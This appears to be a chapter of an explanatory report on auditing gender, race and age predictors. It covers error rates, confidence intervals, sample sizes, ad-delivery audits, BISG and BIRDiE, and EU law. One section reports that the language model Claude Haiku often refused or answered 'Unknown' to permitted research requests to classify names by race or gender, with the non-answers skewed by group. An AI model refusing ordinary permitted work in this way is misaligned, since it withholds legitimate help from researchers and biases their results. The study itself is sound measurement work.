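An auditor should first write down what the predictions are for and whom a mistake would hurt. X infers gender to target advertisements and personalise content. A wrong label does little harm to an advertiser but can distress the user. Among survey participants with an opinion on being unable to remove gender from their accounts, those whom X had misgendered had 68% lower odds of viewing this more favourably. Most people with a correct label said they were fine with the practice.

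The groups to compare depend on the harm and need not be the categories that the predictor returns. X does not label sexual orientation in this setting, but in the pilot it appeared to misgender gay men more often than straight men. The larger audit therefore tested whether X misgenders women more often than men, non-straight people more often than straight people, and people whose gender expression is not conventionally masculine or feminine more often than others.

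Barocas and colleagues would call such a test confirmatory if it also accounted for everything else that affects the errors. An exploratory audit looks for gaps without a fixed hypothesis, and its findings need a second test on new data. Barocas and colleagues consider most well-known audits exploratory because so many factors can affect a predictor's performance.

### Labels, metric and missing answers

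An audit needs reference labels from a source that does not share the predictor's mistakes. In the X audit, users judged their own labels, which suits a study of misgendering better than a stranger's guess would. Their memories of whether they had given Twitter their gender were less reliable, and 61% of users in the pilot did not know. If half the people in the larger audit had entered their gender correctly and forgotten, X's error rate for the genders it inferred would be about 20% instead of the measured 10%.

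The metric should count the harmful mistakes. Here the harm is misgendering, so the auditor needs the share of each group that X misgenders. Precision would be a poor choice because it also depends on how many women and men are in the sample. In *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers* (2023), Hall, Chern and colleagues at Meta show how much this can matter. They tested how well the image model CLIP recognised objects in photos of women and men. Using average precision, which summarises precision across cut-offs, they found no significant overall gap. When they gave both groups the same ratio of photos with and without each object, CLIP did better on photos of men. For some objects, such as earrings and helmets, the gap changed direction.

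Missing answers need their own count. Suppose a predictor gives these results for 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Error among labelled users | Users without a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 800 | 50 | 150 | 5.9% | 20% |
| Men | 900 | 50 | 50 | 5.3% | 10% |

An auditor who ignored the missing answers would report almost equal errors, although twice as many women as men lack a correct label. The same problem arises when one program depends on another. For example, the test of TikTok's age model used only photos in which the app had detected a face.

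### Error rates and their intervals

The table shows two comparisons from the X audit. In both, the errors add up to 72.

| Respondents | Number | Wrong labels | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 367 | 47 | 12.8% |
| Men | 355 | 25 | 7.0% |
| Non-straight | 265 | 48 | 18.1% |
| Straight | 457 | 24 | 5.3% |

Another sample of users would have produced somewhat different rates. A 95% confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved the gap. With *e* for each group's error rate and *n* for its size, the usual formula is

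gap ± 1.96 × √[e₁(1 − e₁)/n₁ + e₂(1 − e₂)/n₂]

The gap between women and men is 5.8 percentage points and the margin is 4.3, so the interval runs from about 1 to 10 points. X probably misgenders women more often than men, but the data are consistent with either a trivial gap or a large one. The gap by sexual orientation is 12.9 points, with an interval from about 8 to 18.

These intervals account only for chance variation, not for differences between the sample and X's users. Of the survey participants, 61% lived in Europe, 28% in Africa and only 5% in North America.

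An interval is also safer to report than a pass-or-fail verdict. If a regulator set a limit of five points, X would fail on its measured gap, although the true gap could easily be smaller. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) examined how such verdicts change when the same models run under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 verdicts whose interval contained the five-point limit changed, and none of the other 43 did.

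Readers of a published audit should check its arithmetic before reusing its numbers. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues list 52 errors among 637 cisgender respondents and 34 among 86 others, which adds up to 86 errors, but they give the total as 72. The 52 is probably a misprint for 38, which would fit both that total and their stated 6% error rate for cisgender people. Their counts for LGBTQ+ respondents also conflict with the stated group sizes. The number of non-straight respondents is off by one in one place, a negligible difference.

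### Combinations of groups

Errors can be concentrated among people who belong to two groups at once. The best-known example is Gender Shades, a study of three commercial programs that classify gender from photos. Barocas and colleagues report that the programs made more errors for darker-skinned women than for women overall or for darker-skinned people overall. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the images in two existing photo collections, so Gender Shades used a new collection built from official photos of parliamentarians in three African and three European countries.

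The pilot offers a first look at combinations of gender and sexual orientation on X (then Twitter). Twitter inferred the wrong gender for 2 of 25 straight men, 6 of 37 straight women and 6 of 24 gay men. The researchers took the difference between gay and straight men as confirmation that Twitter was feminising gay men. But the 17-point gap has an interval from −3 to 37, so it could be due to chance. They had also recruited people through Twitter, and 47 of the 109 were not straight, perhaps because the topic appealed to them. The larger audit later provided much better evidence of a gap by sexual orientation, but it combined women and men.

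### Correcting for several tests

An auditor who compares enough groups will eventually find a gap in error rates by chance. Each comparison yields a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true error rates were equal. Auditors usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant. With 20 independent comparisons and no real gaps, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%.

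The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies every p-value by the number of tests. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The X audit made five comparisons, and the comparison between women and men had a p-value of 0.014. Bonferroni raises this to 0.070, which is no longer significant. It is the fourth smallest of the five p-values, so Holm multiplies it by 2, which gives 0.028.

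The gap between women and men is therefore statistically significant under one correction but not the other. Holm's result deserves more weight because his method protects equally well against false alarms and misses fewer real gaps. Still, an auditor should choose the correction and the list of comparisons before seeing the data. Someone who tests 20 groups and reports only the three largest gaps still needs to correct for all 20 tests.

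### Looking for the cause

In the X audit, "women" and "men" appear to mean respondents of female and male sex, so both groups include some people who identify as neither women nor men. When the researchers excluded these people, X had misgendered 26 of 339 women and 13 of 341 men, and the gap in error rates shrank from 5.8 percentage points to 3.9. By subtraction, the 42 excluded people accounted for 33 of the 72 errors. X offered only two genders, so it had no correct label for them. Nine of the 42 still accepted their label, perhaps because it matched their sex.

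The researchers then used logistic regression to model several traits together. The table converts their coefficients into odds ratios, so a ratio of 2 means a trait doubles the odds of misgendering. Every model also accounts for age, continent, time spent on X and the main topic the person uses it for.

| Trait | Modelled separately | Modelled together | 95% interval, together |
|---|---|---|---|
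| Non-cisgender expression | 9.7 | 7.4 | 3.8–14.4 |
| Female sex | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.9–3.0 |
| Non-straight orientation | 3.6 | 1.6 | 0.8–3.2 |

Gender expression remained a strong predictor of misgendering in the joint model, while sex and sexual orientation were no longer statistically significant. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues suggest that orientation affects the label largely through gender expression. If so, a gay man who presents as conventionally masculine might face little more risk than a straight man who does the same. But the intervals for sex and orientation still include a threefold increase in the odds, so these traits may have effects of their own.

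The joint model does not cancel the original gaps either. X still gave more women than men a wrong label, whatever the reason. Barocas and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a face recognition system works worse for women because it fails on a hairstyle that more women wear. It is still reasonable to say that the system works worse for women, and a developer who knows about the hairstyle knows what to repair.

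An auditor can separate such factors in two common ways. The first is to hold a factor constant, for example by comparing only women and men with exactly 100 posts. This removes differences in how much people post, but it would miss the problem if a predictor fails mainly on women who post little. The second is to vary the factor, for example by testing at 10, 100 and 1,000 posts. This would reveal that failure, but it requires enough women and men at each level.

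Reading individual mistakes can reveal causes that statistical models don't include. Hall and colleagues found that "base" usually meant a baseball base in photos of men and the bottom of an object in photos of women, so CLIP had two different tasks under one label. They also found that annotators had labelled pairs of animals "mother" and "child", which put animal photos into the comparison of women and men.

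An auditor who controls the inputs can also remove the name, photo or posts one at a time. If removing the name closes the gap, the name is probably responsible. This test was not possible in the survey of X users. One respondent whom X had labelled male suspected that posts about research and politics were the reason, but only X could have checked.

### Why small groups defeat audits

An audit's power is the probability that it will detect a real gap of a given size. For 80% power and a 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

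7.85 × [e₁(1 − e₁) + e₂(1 − e₂)] ÷ (e₁ − e₂)²

The table applies this to a predictor that is wrong for 5% of users in one group.

| Error rate in the other group | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 6% | 8,150 |
| 8% | 1,050 |
| 15% | 140 |
| 25% | 46 |

Halving the gap between two groups' error rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed to detect it. Detecting a difference between error rates of 13% and 7% with 80% power takes about 390 people per group, so the X audit, with 367 women and 355 men, was slightly too small. For most smaller groups, the shortfall was much larger. Only 3.8% of participants lived in Asia, and fewer than half of all participants qualified for the label check. Finding 1,050 suitable people in Asia the same way would require about 59,000 survey participants in total.

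Small subgroups also limit medical audits, even those that use hospital records. *KAISEN* (2026) describes a benchmark that divides patients into 78 subgroups to test clinical risk models. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30. None came near the roughly 8,000 patients that the researchers thought necessary to detect a gap of five percentage points in the share of true cases found.

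A large random sample can still hide a high error rate in a small subgroup. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives a calculation for a system that fails for 15% of a subgroup making up 1% of users, and for 2% of everyone else. The system would pass an audit with a 5% failure limit about 85% of the time if the auditor sampled 400 random users, and almost every time with 1,600. To guarantee the limit for the subgroup as well, the auditor would need 31,200 users.

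Even a perfect result can be uninformative when a group is small. Suppose an audit of 400 people includes 40 from one group, and the predictor is right about all 40. If its true error rate for that group were 5%, it would still make no mistakes in 13% of such samples. The auditor therefore cannot rule out a rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence.

The standard interval is also unreliable for small groups. Neither of the two lesbian respondents in the pilot had a wrong label, so the formula gives an error rate of 0% with a margin of zero, although two people are far too few to justify that certainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) recommends a Bayesian interval whenever any count in a comparison is below 30. The method first treats every error rate as equally likely, then updates those probabilities with the observed counts and reports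 the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. For two people and no errors, the interval runs from about 1% to 71%.

Their rule requires the Bayesian method even for comparing women and men on X, because only 25 men had wrong labels. Using it barely changes the interval, which is about 1 to 10 points. The choice of method matters much more for groups of five or ten.

Ferrara and colleagues also calculate when a group is too small to show any disadvantage. If a program rejects half of all applicants, their test detects a disadvantage in a group of ten only if at least nine are rejected. If the program rejects 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. The test can't detect a disadvantage in a smaller group, so an auditor's report of "no significant gap" there is uninformative.

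*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such groups unresolved and publishing their size, raw error rate and interval, along with the smallest gap the audit could have detected. In its simulations, an audit detected a 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when the group had five people and 95% when it had 120. Auditors can collect more data or merge similar groups, but merging may hide the gap they are looking for.

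Auditors can also look at how the system works. X's settings offered only two genders, so nonbinary users could not get a correct label. Auditors can establish this from the settings alone, but they need a survey to learn how many people it affects.

### Gap, ratio or worst group

An auditor can summarise the error rates in several ways. The table compares three invented gender predictors. The middle one has error rates close to those of X.

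| Predictor | Women's error | Men's error | Gap in points | Ratio | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1% | 3 | 4.0 | 4% |
| B | 13% | 7% | 6 | 1.9 | 13% |
| C | 15% | 14% | 1 | 1.1 | 15% |

Which predictor is worst depends on the measure. A has the highest ratio, B has the largest gap, and C has the highest error in its worst group. A company that chose the smallest gap or the smallest ratio would use C, which misgenders 150 of every 1,000 women, compared with 40 for A.

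The absolute gap shows how many extra people the predictor harms in the worse-off group, so it suits decisions about the scale of a problem. A ratio shows how unevenly the risk falls. It is more sensitive than the gap when errors are rare, but it can look alarming when both rates are tiny. It also changes if the auditor compares correct labels instead of errors, which was a weakness of the 20% rule in Australia's age-check trial. Worst-group error is the error rate for the group the predictor serves worst. It leaves out every other group, and a small group can have the highest rate by chance.

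*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) proposes a fourth measure, the number of people needed to detect the bias. A smaller number means more bias. The formula above gives about 420 people per group for A, 390 for B and 19,500 for C. By this measure, A and B are almost equally biased, although A makes far fewer mistakes.

The simplest safeguard is to publish every group's error rate and size, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they need. If a predictor has to be chosen on a single measure, worst-group error is the best of the four here, because it does not improve when errors are equalised by making men's predictions worse. It should be reported with a minimum group size or a confidence interval.

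### Outside audits and company tests

Outsiders audited X by asking its users, so they didn't need the company's cooperation. Barocas and colleagues expect outside audits to be more credible than a developer's own, especially when the results are embarrassing. Outside audits can also lead companies to change their products. Follow-up research found that the three companies audited in Gender Shades had addressed the gaps.

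User surveys miss anyone who cannot find the prediction. On a computer, X users had to go through several menus and enter a password to see their assigned gender. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues found no way to see it in the mobile app, so users who have only a phone may be missing from the results. Surveys also miss people who don't want to discuss their gender. Surveys show only the final label, so an auditor who sees "male" cannot tell whether the score was 0.51 or 0.99, or whether a different cut-off would have prevented the mistake.

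Access to a platform's data could fill some of these gaps. European privacy law gives people a right of access to their personal data, though lawyers disagree about whether this includes inferences such as gender. People can normally request only their own data, so an auditor would have to recruit volunteers and collect their files one by one. A platform could instead hand over predictions for millions of accounts. That would solve the sample size problem, but the platform would decide which accounts to include. If it left out accounts without a prediction, the auditor could not calculate coverage.

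A company can test its predictor before releasing it and examine each component separately. It also knows which data the model used, so it can find causes of errors that outsiders can only guess at. Yet companies seldom publish such tests, and a published test can hide unequal errors without containing any false figures. The company might report only a single average, merge the groups with the worst results, or use the ages that users entered at sign-up as the reference labels.

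It would be better for outsiders to recruit the users, collect their self-reported age, gender and race, and choose the groups and the metric in advance. The company would then run its predictor on those accounts and return every score, noting which accounts received none. NIST already does something similar for facial age estimation, running companies' algorithms on its own collection of photos.

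Such a test would still take place outside the product. Barocas and colleagues distinguish between testing in a laboratory and testing where people use a system, because lighting, behaviour and human decisions affect the outcome. For an age check on a social media platform, the outcome also depends on the cut-off, the number of retries and the appeals process. An audit of the predictor alone could find equal errors across groups even if one group lost more accounts because fewer of its members had a document to appeal with.

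## Using predicted attributes to measure discrimination

Auditors use predicted race or gender to check for discrimination in other systems, such as those that deliver advertisements or rank job applicants. They compare outcomes between the predicted groups, so prediction errors distort the gap they measure, usually by making it look smaller.

### Why auditors predict race and gender

To find out whether a platform shows a job advertisement to fewer Black users, an auditor has to know which users are Black, and the platform itself may not know. Wang and Singh (2023), in *Mitigating demographic bias of machine learning models on social media*, note that Facebook requires a gender and a date of birth to open an account, while LinkedIn requires neither. Researchers can link survey answers to accounts with users' consent, but this costs too much for studies of millions of people. Only a few US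 states have voter files that record race.

Companies have the same problem when they test their own products. According to Imana, Korolova and Heidemann's *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, some platforms ask users to volunteer their demographic information. Airbnb has people judge users' apparent race from names and photos, and LinkedIn predicts age from graduation dates and gender from first names.

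The law also limits what auditors can collect. US lenders often may not record an applicant's race. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing data about racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Age and gender are ordinary personal data, which has looser rules. Predicting race instead of asking for it may not avoid the ban. Imana and colleagues note that inferred attributes may count as personal data that requires consent.

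The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, added an exception for bias testing. Providers of high-risk AI systems may process sensitive data such as race only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must limit access to the data and delete it afterwards. Systems for placing targeted job advertisements can count as high-risk, but most systems that rank posts do not. The exception applies to providers, so it gives little help to outside auditors.

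The Act also bans biometric categorisation systems that infer an individual's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data such as a face. The ban does not cover age or gender, and it exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired image datasets. It also does not cover predicting race from names, because a name is not biometric data, but the GDPR still applies.

Both laws are changing. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR and the AI Act, including a plan to extend the bias-testing exception beyond high-risk systems (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Parliament approved the AI Act amendments in June 2026 (European Parliament, 2026, *AI Act*), and the Council approved them later that month (EUbusiness, 2026, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*). An auditor therefore needs to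 check the amended wording of the exception. The GDPR amendments were still under negotiation in the autumn, and EU governments agreed on their own position only on 21 October (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*).

### How errors shrink a gap

Suppose a platform shows a job advertisement to 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. An auditor predicts each user's group, with a precision of 90% for A and 70% for B.

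| Predicted group | Really in A | Really in B | Saw the advertisement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (100 users) | 90 | 10 | 45 + 3 = 48 | 48% |
| B (100 users) | 30 | 70 | 15 + 21 = 36 | 36% |

The auditor measures a gap of 12 points, because each predicted group contains members of the other. In general, let *a* and *b* be the true rates and *P* the precision for each group. The measured gap is

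[P_A × a + (1 − P_A) × b] − [P_B × b + (1 − P_B) × a] = (a − b) × (P_A + P_B − 1)

Here the multiplier is 0.9 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.6. If the two precisions add up to 1, the measured gap disappears, and if they add up to less than 1, it reverses.

Precision depends on the mix of users, so the same predictor can shrink a gap more in one sample than in another. Suppose it recognises 80% of the members of each group. If the groups are equal in size, precision is 80% for both, and a true gap of 20 points appears as 12 points. If group A makes up a tenth of the users, precision falls to 31% for group A and rises to 97% for group B, and the gap appears as less than 6 points. An audit can therefore miss discrimination against a small minority even if the predictor is no worse at recognising its members.

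The formula assumes that once a user's true group is known, the prediction provides no further information about the outcome. This assumption fails if the platform treats users differently based on their names. Suppose it shows the advertisement to 50% of users whose names suggest group A and 30% of those whose names suggest group B, whatever their true group, and the auditor predicts groups from the same names. The auditor measures a gap of 20 points. In the table above, the advertisement would reach 45% of the 120 true members of group A and 32.5% of the 80 true members of group B, a gap of only 12.5 points. The measured gap therefore overstates the difference by self-identified race, although it correctly measures how the platform treats names.

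### Testing advertisements in pairs

An advertisement can reach fewer women than men for reasons unrelated to the platform's algorithm. Fewer women may be online that day, or other advertisers may be paying more to reach them. Auditors therefore run two advertisements at the same time for the same audience. One might be for a job held mostly by men and the other for a job held mostly by women. These factors affect both advertisements equally, so if the share of women differs between their viewers, the delivery algorithm is responsible.

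Imana and colleagues describe one such audit, which found racial and gender bias in Facebook's delivery of job and housing advertisements even though the auditors had targeted all groups equally. The audit contributed to a US Department of Justice lawsuit, and in 2022 Meta agreed to build a system that reduces such differences. That system uses BISG to measure the racial mix of an advertisement's viewers. Meta has acknowledged that BISG misclassifies people, but Imana and colleagues could not tell whether the system corrects for this. If it doesn't, it could stop adjusting an advertisement's delivery before the true difference is gone.

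Imana and colleagues use a calculated example to show the effect of prediction errors. An auditor uses BISG to choose 15,000 people labelled Black and 15,000 labelled White. According to North Carolina voter records, half of the people labelled Black are not Black, and 14% of those labelled White are Black. Among the Black and White people in the audience, 33% are therefore Black instead of 50%. The platform shows a neutral advertisement to 6.5% of everyone, and a skewed one to 5.7% of Black people and 7.3% of everyone else.

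| | True race | Predicted race | Predicted race, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of viewers, neutral advertisement | 50.0% | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| Black share of viewers, skewed advertisement | 43.5% | 47.8% | 27.6% |
| Gap in points | 6.5 | 2.2 | 5.5 |
| Test statistic (significant above 1.64) | 4.07 | 1.39 | 3.73 |

With predicted race, the gap shrinks to about a third of its true size and is no longer statistically significant. The formula gives a similar result, a multiplier of 0.36 for precisions of 50% and 86%.

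Imana and colleagues proved that, on average and under their assumptions, errors can hide skew but not exaggerate it, though they had expected that errors might do both. If the platform treats both advertisements alike, the errors affect them equally and cancel out. If it doesn't, the errors mix the groups, which always makes the two sets of viewers look more alike.

The correction uses only totals, because platforms don't report data on individuals. The auditor first estimates how often the labels are wrong, using people from the same population whose race is known. The platform then reports that 976 people labelled Black and 1,065 labelled White saw the skewed advertisement. These totals give two equations, which the auditor solves to find an overall delivery rate of 6.5% and a skew of 13% against Black users. From these, the auditor calculates that about 422 of the viewers labelled Black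 and 122 of those labelled White were Black, or 544 in all. The corrected gap is 5.5 points instead of 6.5 because a third of the real audience was Black, rather than half.

The corrected estimate is much better than the uncorrected one, but the corrected test overstates the significance of the skew. It treats the 544 as a direct count of viewers, but the number is calculated from the same two noisy totals as before. Multiplying a small gap also multiplies the chance variation in it. A test that allowed for this would give a result close to the original 1.39. By a rough calculation, an auditor who used the published test on this audience would find significant skew in about a quarter of audits of a fair platform, instead of the intended 5%. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that their method models the expected error but not its variance, and their simulations did not test for false alarms.

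A larger audience or a stricter cut-off is a safer remedy. In the simulations, an uncorrected audit of 10,000 people missed skews of roughly 9% to 27% that an audit using true race would have found. With 60,000 people, the range fell to between 3% and 10%. Raising BISG's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.9 for the smaller audience narrowed the range to between 9% and 13%. But the stricter cut-off excludes people whose race is hard to predict from their names and addresses, and the platform may treat them differently from the people who remain.

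The proof also assumes that the algorithm responds to users' true race and not to their names. Imana and colleagues find this plausible for Meta because its delivery system uses detailed records of users' behaviour.

### Reducing bias with predicted gender

Most methods for reducing a gap between groups also require knowing each user's group. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested whether predicted groups are good enough for this purpose. One experiment used the tweets of 736 US politicians whose gender was known. A classifier predicted each politician's party, and the researchers compared how often it assigned a given party label to women and to men. Their fairness score is the ratio of the two rates. A score of 1 means the rates are equal, and the four-fifths rule described earlier sets the minimum at 0.8.

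The researchers tried six methods. Some changed the training data, for example by giving more weight to under-represented groups. Others penalised unequal results during training, and one set a separate cut-off for each gender after training. Three existing programs supplied the predicted genders, which were right for 83% to 88% of men but only 57% to 68% of women.

| | Fairness score | Balanced accuracy for party |
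|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.52 | 84% |
| Six methods, predicted gender | 0.67–0.73 | 82%–84% |
| Six methods, true gender | 0.84–0.94 | 83%–84% |

With predicted gender, the best method achieved about half of the improvement possible with true gender. Every method passed the 0.8 threshold with true gender, but none did with predicted gender. Differences between the methods mean little because the test set had only about 147 people, a fifth of the data.

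A higher score is not necessarily better here. If the women in the dataset really were less likely to be Republicans, an accurate classifier should have labeled them Republican less often. The score would make more sense for a decision such as whom to show a job advertisement.

The researchers also changed a known attribute at random in two other datasets, on reoffending and credit card defaults. When the attribute was 75% accurate, all six methods for reducing bias still gave fairer results than using none, and the researchers recommend 75% as the minimum accuracy. When the labels were wrong more often than right, four of the methods made the results less fair, because they favoured the group that already had an advantage.

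The 75% rule may be too lenient for ranking. Imana and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a fair-ranking algorithm that used predicted race produced unfair rankings unless the predictions were highly accurate. A company that has only predictions also cannot check its results as the researchers did, by calculating fairness scores from true gender. It would have to use the same faulty labels both to correct unfairness and to test whether the correction worked.

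### When a language model declines to answer

Missing predictions can also distort a measured gap. Pipal and colleagues gave three language models the names of the North Carolina voters described earlier and compared the models' predictions with those of older tools, including pyethnicity, a neural network trained on voter files. The table covers the 17,998 voters who reported one of the four main categories.

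| Tool | Voters labelled | Right among labelled voters | Right among all voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |

Haiku mostly labelled the easy names, so it can look like the best tool when missing answers aren't counted. Among the voters whom both tools labelled, pyethnicity was right for 90.0% and Haiku for 89.3%. When the researchers kept only the most confident half of pyethnicity's predictions, its accuracy rose to 94.1%.

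Haiku gave no usable label for 75% of Black voters and 68% of White voters, compared with 29% of Asian and 18% of Hispanic voters. It correctly identified only 17% of all Black voters. Some of the unusable answers were refusals to classify anyone by race, but more were "Unknown".

Small changes to the request had large effects. In a trial with 200 voters, Haiku labeled half of them under the standard wording, and 80% of those labels were right. Telling Haiku that the results were for academic research raised coverage to 82% but lowered accuracy to 61%. Asking for "ethnic or cultural background" instead of race reduced coverage to 1%. In a separate test, adding the voter's county reduced coverage from 54% to 31%, although it should have made the task easier. Pipal and colleagues suggest that the model refuses more often when a request seems to concern an identifiable person. The standard wording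 also described the voters as academic authors, which may have influenced the guesses.

Gender requests showed the same trade-off. Haiku answered "Unknown" for 92% of the 10,000 Chinese names in the study. When it was asked in a smaller trial whether each name was more common among men or women, the share of names it classified rose from 8% to 100%. But its agreement with the name's more common gender fell from 94% to 55%, little better than chance.

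The missing answers did more harm because they were not random within each race. Black voters labelled "Unknown" had an average age of 55, compared with 50 for all Black voters, so those whom Haiku did label were younger than Black voters in general. White voters in the sample were 4.3 years older than Black voters on average, but Haiku's labels gave a gap of 10.3 years. Of the 6 extra years, 4.4 came from the voters it left out and the rest from wrong labels. Distinctive first names may be more common among younger Black voters, which would make them easier to classify, although the study could not confirm this. Weighting the labelled voters by race would not help, because the missing voters differ from labelled voters of the same race.

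Filling in the missing labels with pyethnicity's brought the estimated age gap to within about 0.1 years of the true gap. It did not improve overall accuracy, because the tools tend to fail on the same names. Among the voters pyethnicity got wrong, the language models were right about only 11% to 21% of those they labelled.

Language models did better in a third test, on 300 political scientists whose race an assistant had judged from public profiles. Haiku was right for 89.5% of those it labelled and pyethnicity for 71%. The sample deliberately included difficult names. When the results were weighted to represent all cited authors, Haiku was about as accurate as a census-based surname tool, and each labelled about two thirds of the authors. The researchers queried Haiku and Gemini in March 2026, and newer models may decline more or fewer requests.

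### Probability weighting and BIRDiE

Giving each person a single label discards the uncertainty in the prediction. Two other methods use the predicted probabilities, but they make almost opposite assumptions. Suppose a sample has 100 voters named Washington, of whom 80 are Black and 20 White, and 100 named Miller, of whom 20 are Black and 80 White. Sixty of the Washingtons and 30 of the Millers are Democrats. The researcher knows these totals but not the race of any individual.

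- **Single labels** count every Washington as Black and every Miller as White. The Democratic shares are 60% and 30%, a gap of 30 points.
- **Probability weighting** counts each Washington as 0.8 of a Black voter and 0.2 of a White one, and the reverse for each Miller. The Black share is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30%, or 54%, and the White share is 36%, a gap of 18 points.
- **BIRDiE** looks for one Democratic share per race that explains the totals for both names. Here the answer is 70% for Black voters and 20% for White voters, a gap of 50 points, since 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60% and 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%.

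With thousands of names, BIRDiE calculates its estimates iteratively. It first uses BISG's probabilities to estimate each race's Democratic share, then uses each voter's party to update the probability of their race. If the shares are 70% for Black voters and 20% for other voters, the probability that a Democrat called Miller is Black rises from 20% to 47%. BIRDiE then recalculates the shares from the new probabilities and repeats the process until the numbers stop changing.

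The right method depends on why the Washingtons are more often Democrats. BIRDiE assumes that name and party are unrelated among people of the same race in the same place. If so, the true gap is 50 points. Probability weighting is accurate if race and party are unrelated among people with the same name in the same place. If 60% of Washingtons and 30% of Millers are Democrats regardless of race, the true gap is 18 points. Both explanations fit the totals exactly, so a larger sample of the same data could not show which is correct.

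BIRDiE's assumption is more plausible for the White–Black gap in party registration, and Pipal and colleagues could check the results against the voters' own reports. The BISG rows below use surname and county.

| Method | Black share of voters | Gap in Democratic registration | Gap in average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 25.0% | 52.9 points | 4.3 years |
| Single labels, Claude Haiku | 9.7% | 33.8 points | 10.3 years |
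| Single labels, pyethnicity | 22.2% | 27.2 points | 3.8 years |
| Single labels, BISG | 21.9% | 23.1 points | 1.7 years |
| Probability weighting, pyethnicity | 24.7% | 20.6 points | 3.3 years |
| Probability weighting, BISG | 22.0% | 16.2 points | 0.9 years |
| BIRDiE with BISG | 22.3% | 54.1 points | 4.9 years |

Every tool's single labels understated the registration gap, by 36% (Haiku) to 65%. BIRDiE's estimate of the gap was off by 1.2 points, which could be chance. But probability weighting with pyethnicity gave the most accurate estimate of how many voters were Black, so a researcher who needs a head count should not choose a tool by how well it measures gaps.

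BIRDiE's assumption fails when names are related to the outcome among people of the same race. This can happen when people take a spouse's surname. In the study of married surnames described earlier, Dasanaike found that among Asian women registered with one of the two main parties, those with a White partner were less often Democrats than those with an Asian partner. It can also happen when people discriminate by name. If a landlord ignores applicants called Washington whatever their race, BIRDiE will count the whole effect as racial and overstate the racial gap. Pipal and colleagues checked for such a relationship in their data. Among voters of the same race and county, they found no link between party or age and how typical a surname was of Black voters, but they call this a limited test.

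BIRDiE also depends on good starting probabilities. The typical county had fewer than 80 voters in the sample, so versions of the model that estimated a separate gap for each county often could not distinguish Black from White voters. With surnames alone, these versions understated the overall registration gap by 9 and 12 points. With census tracts, which are much smaller than counties, every version came within 2.3 points. A researcher without self-reports can run several versions and treat wide disagreement as a warning, although versions that agree closely may still be wrong.

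Better individual labels did not make BIRDiE more accurate. Adding a language model's answers to BISG raised the share of voters labelled correctly from 74% to 78–79%, but BIRDiE's error in estimating the registration gap was then 3.4 to 5.4 points. One likely reason is that the language model and BISG both used the voter's surname, so combining them counted that evidence twice and made the probabilities too extreme.

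Advertising audits usually cannot use BIRDiE, because it needs each person's outcome and platforms report only totals. It also has no tested equivalent for gender or for names outside the United States. In those cases, Pipal and colleagues recommend collecting the true attribute for a small part of the sample and using it to check whether the predictions make the measured gap too large or too small, and whether people without a prediction have different outcomes from others in their group.
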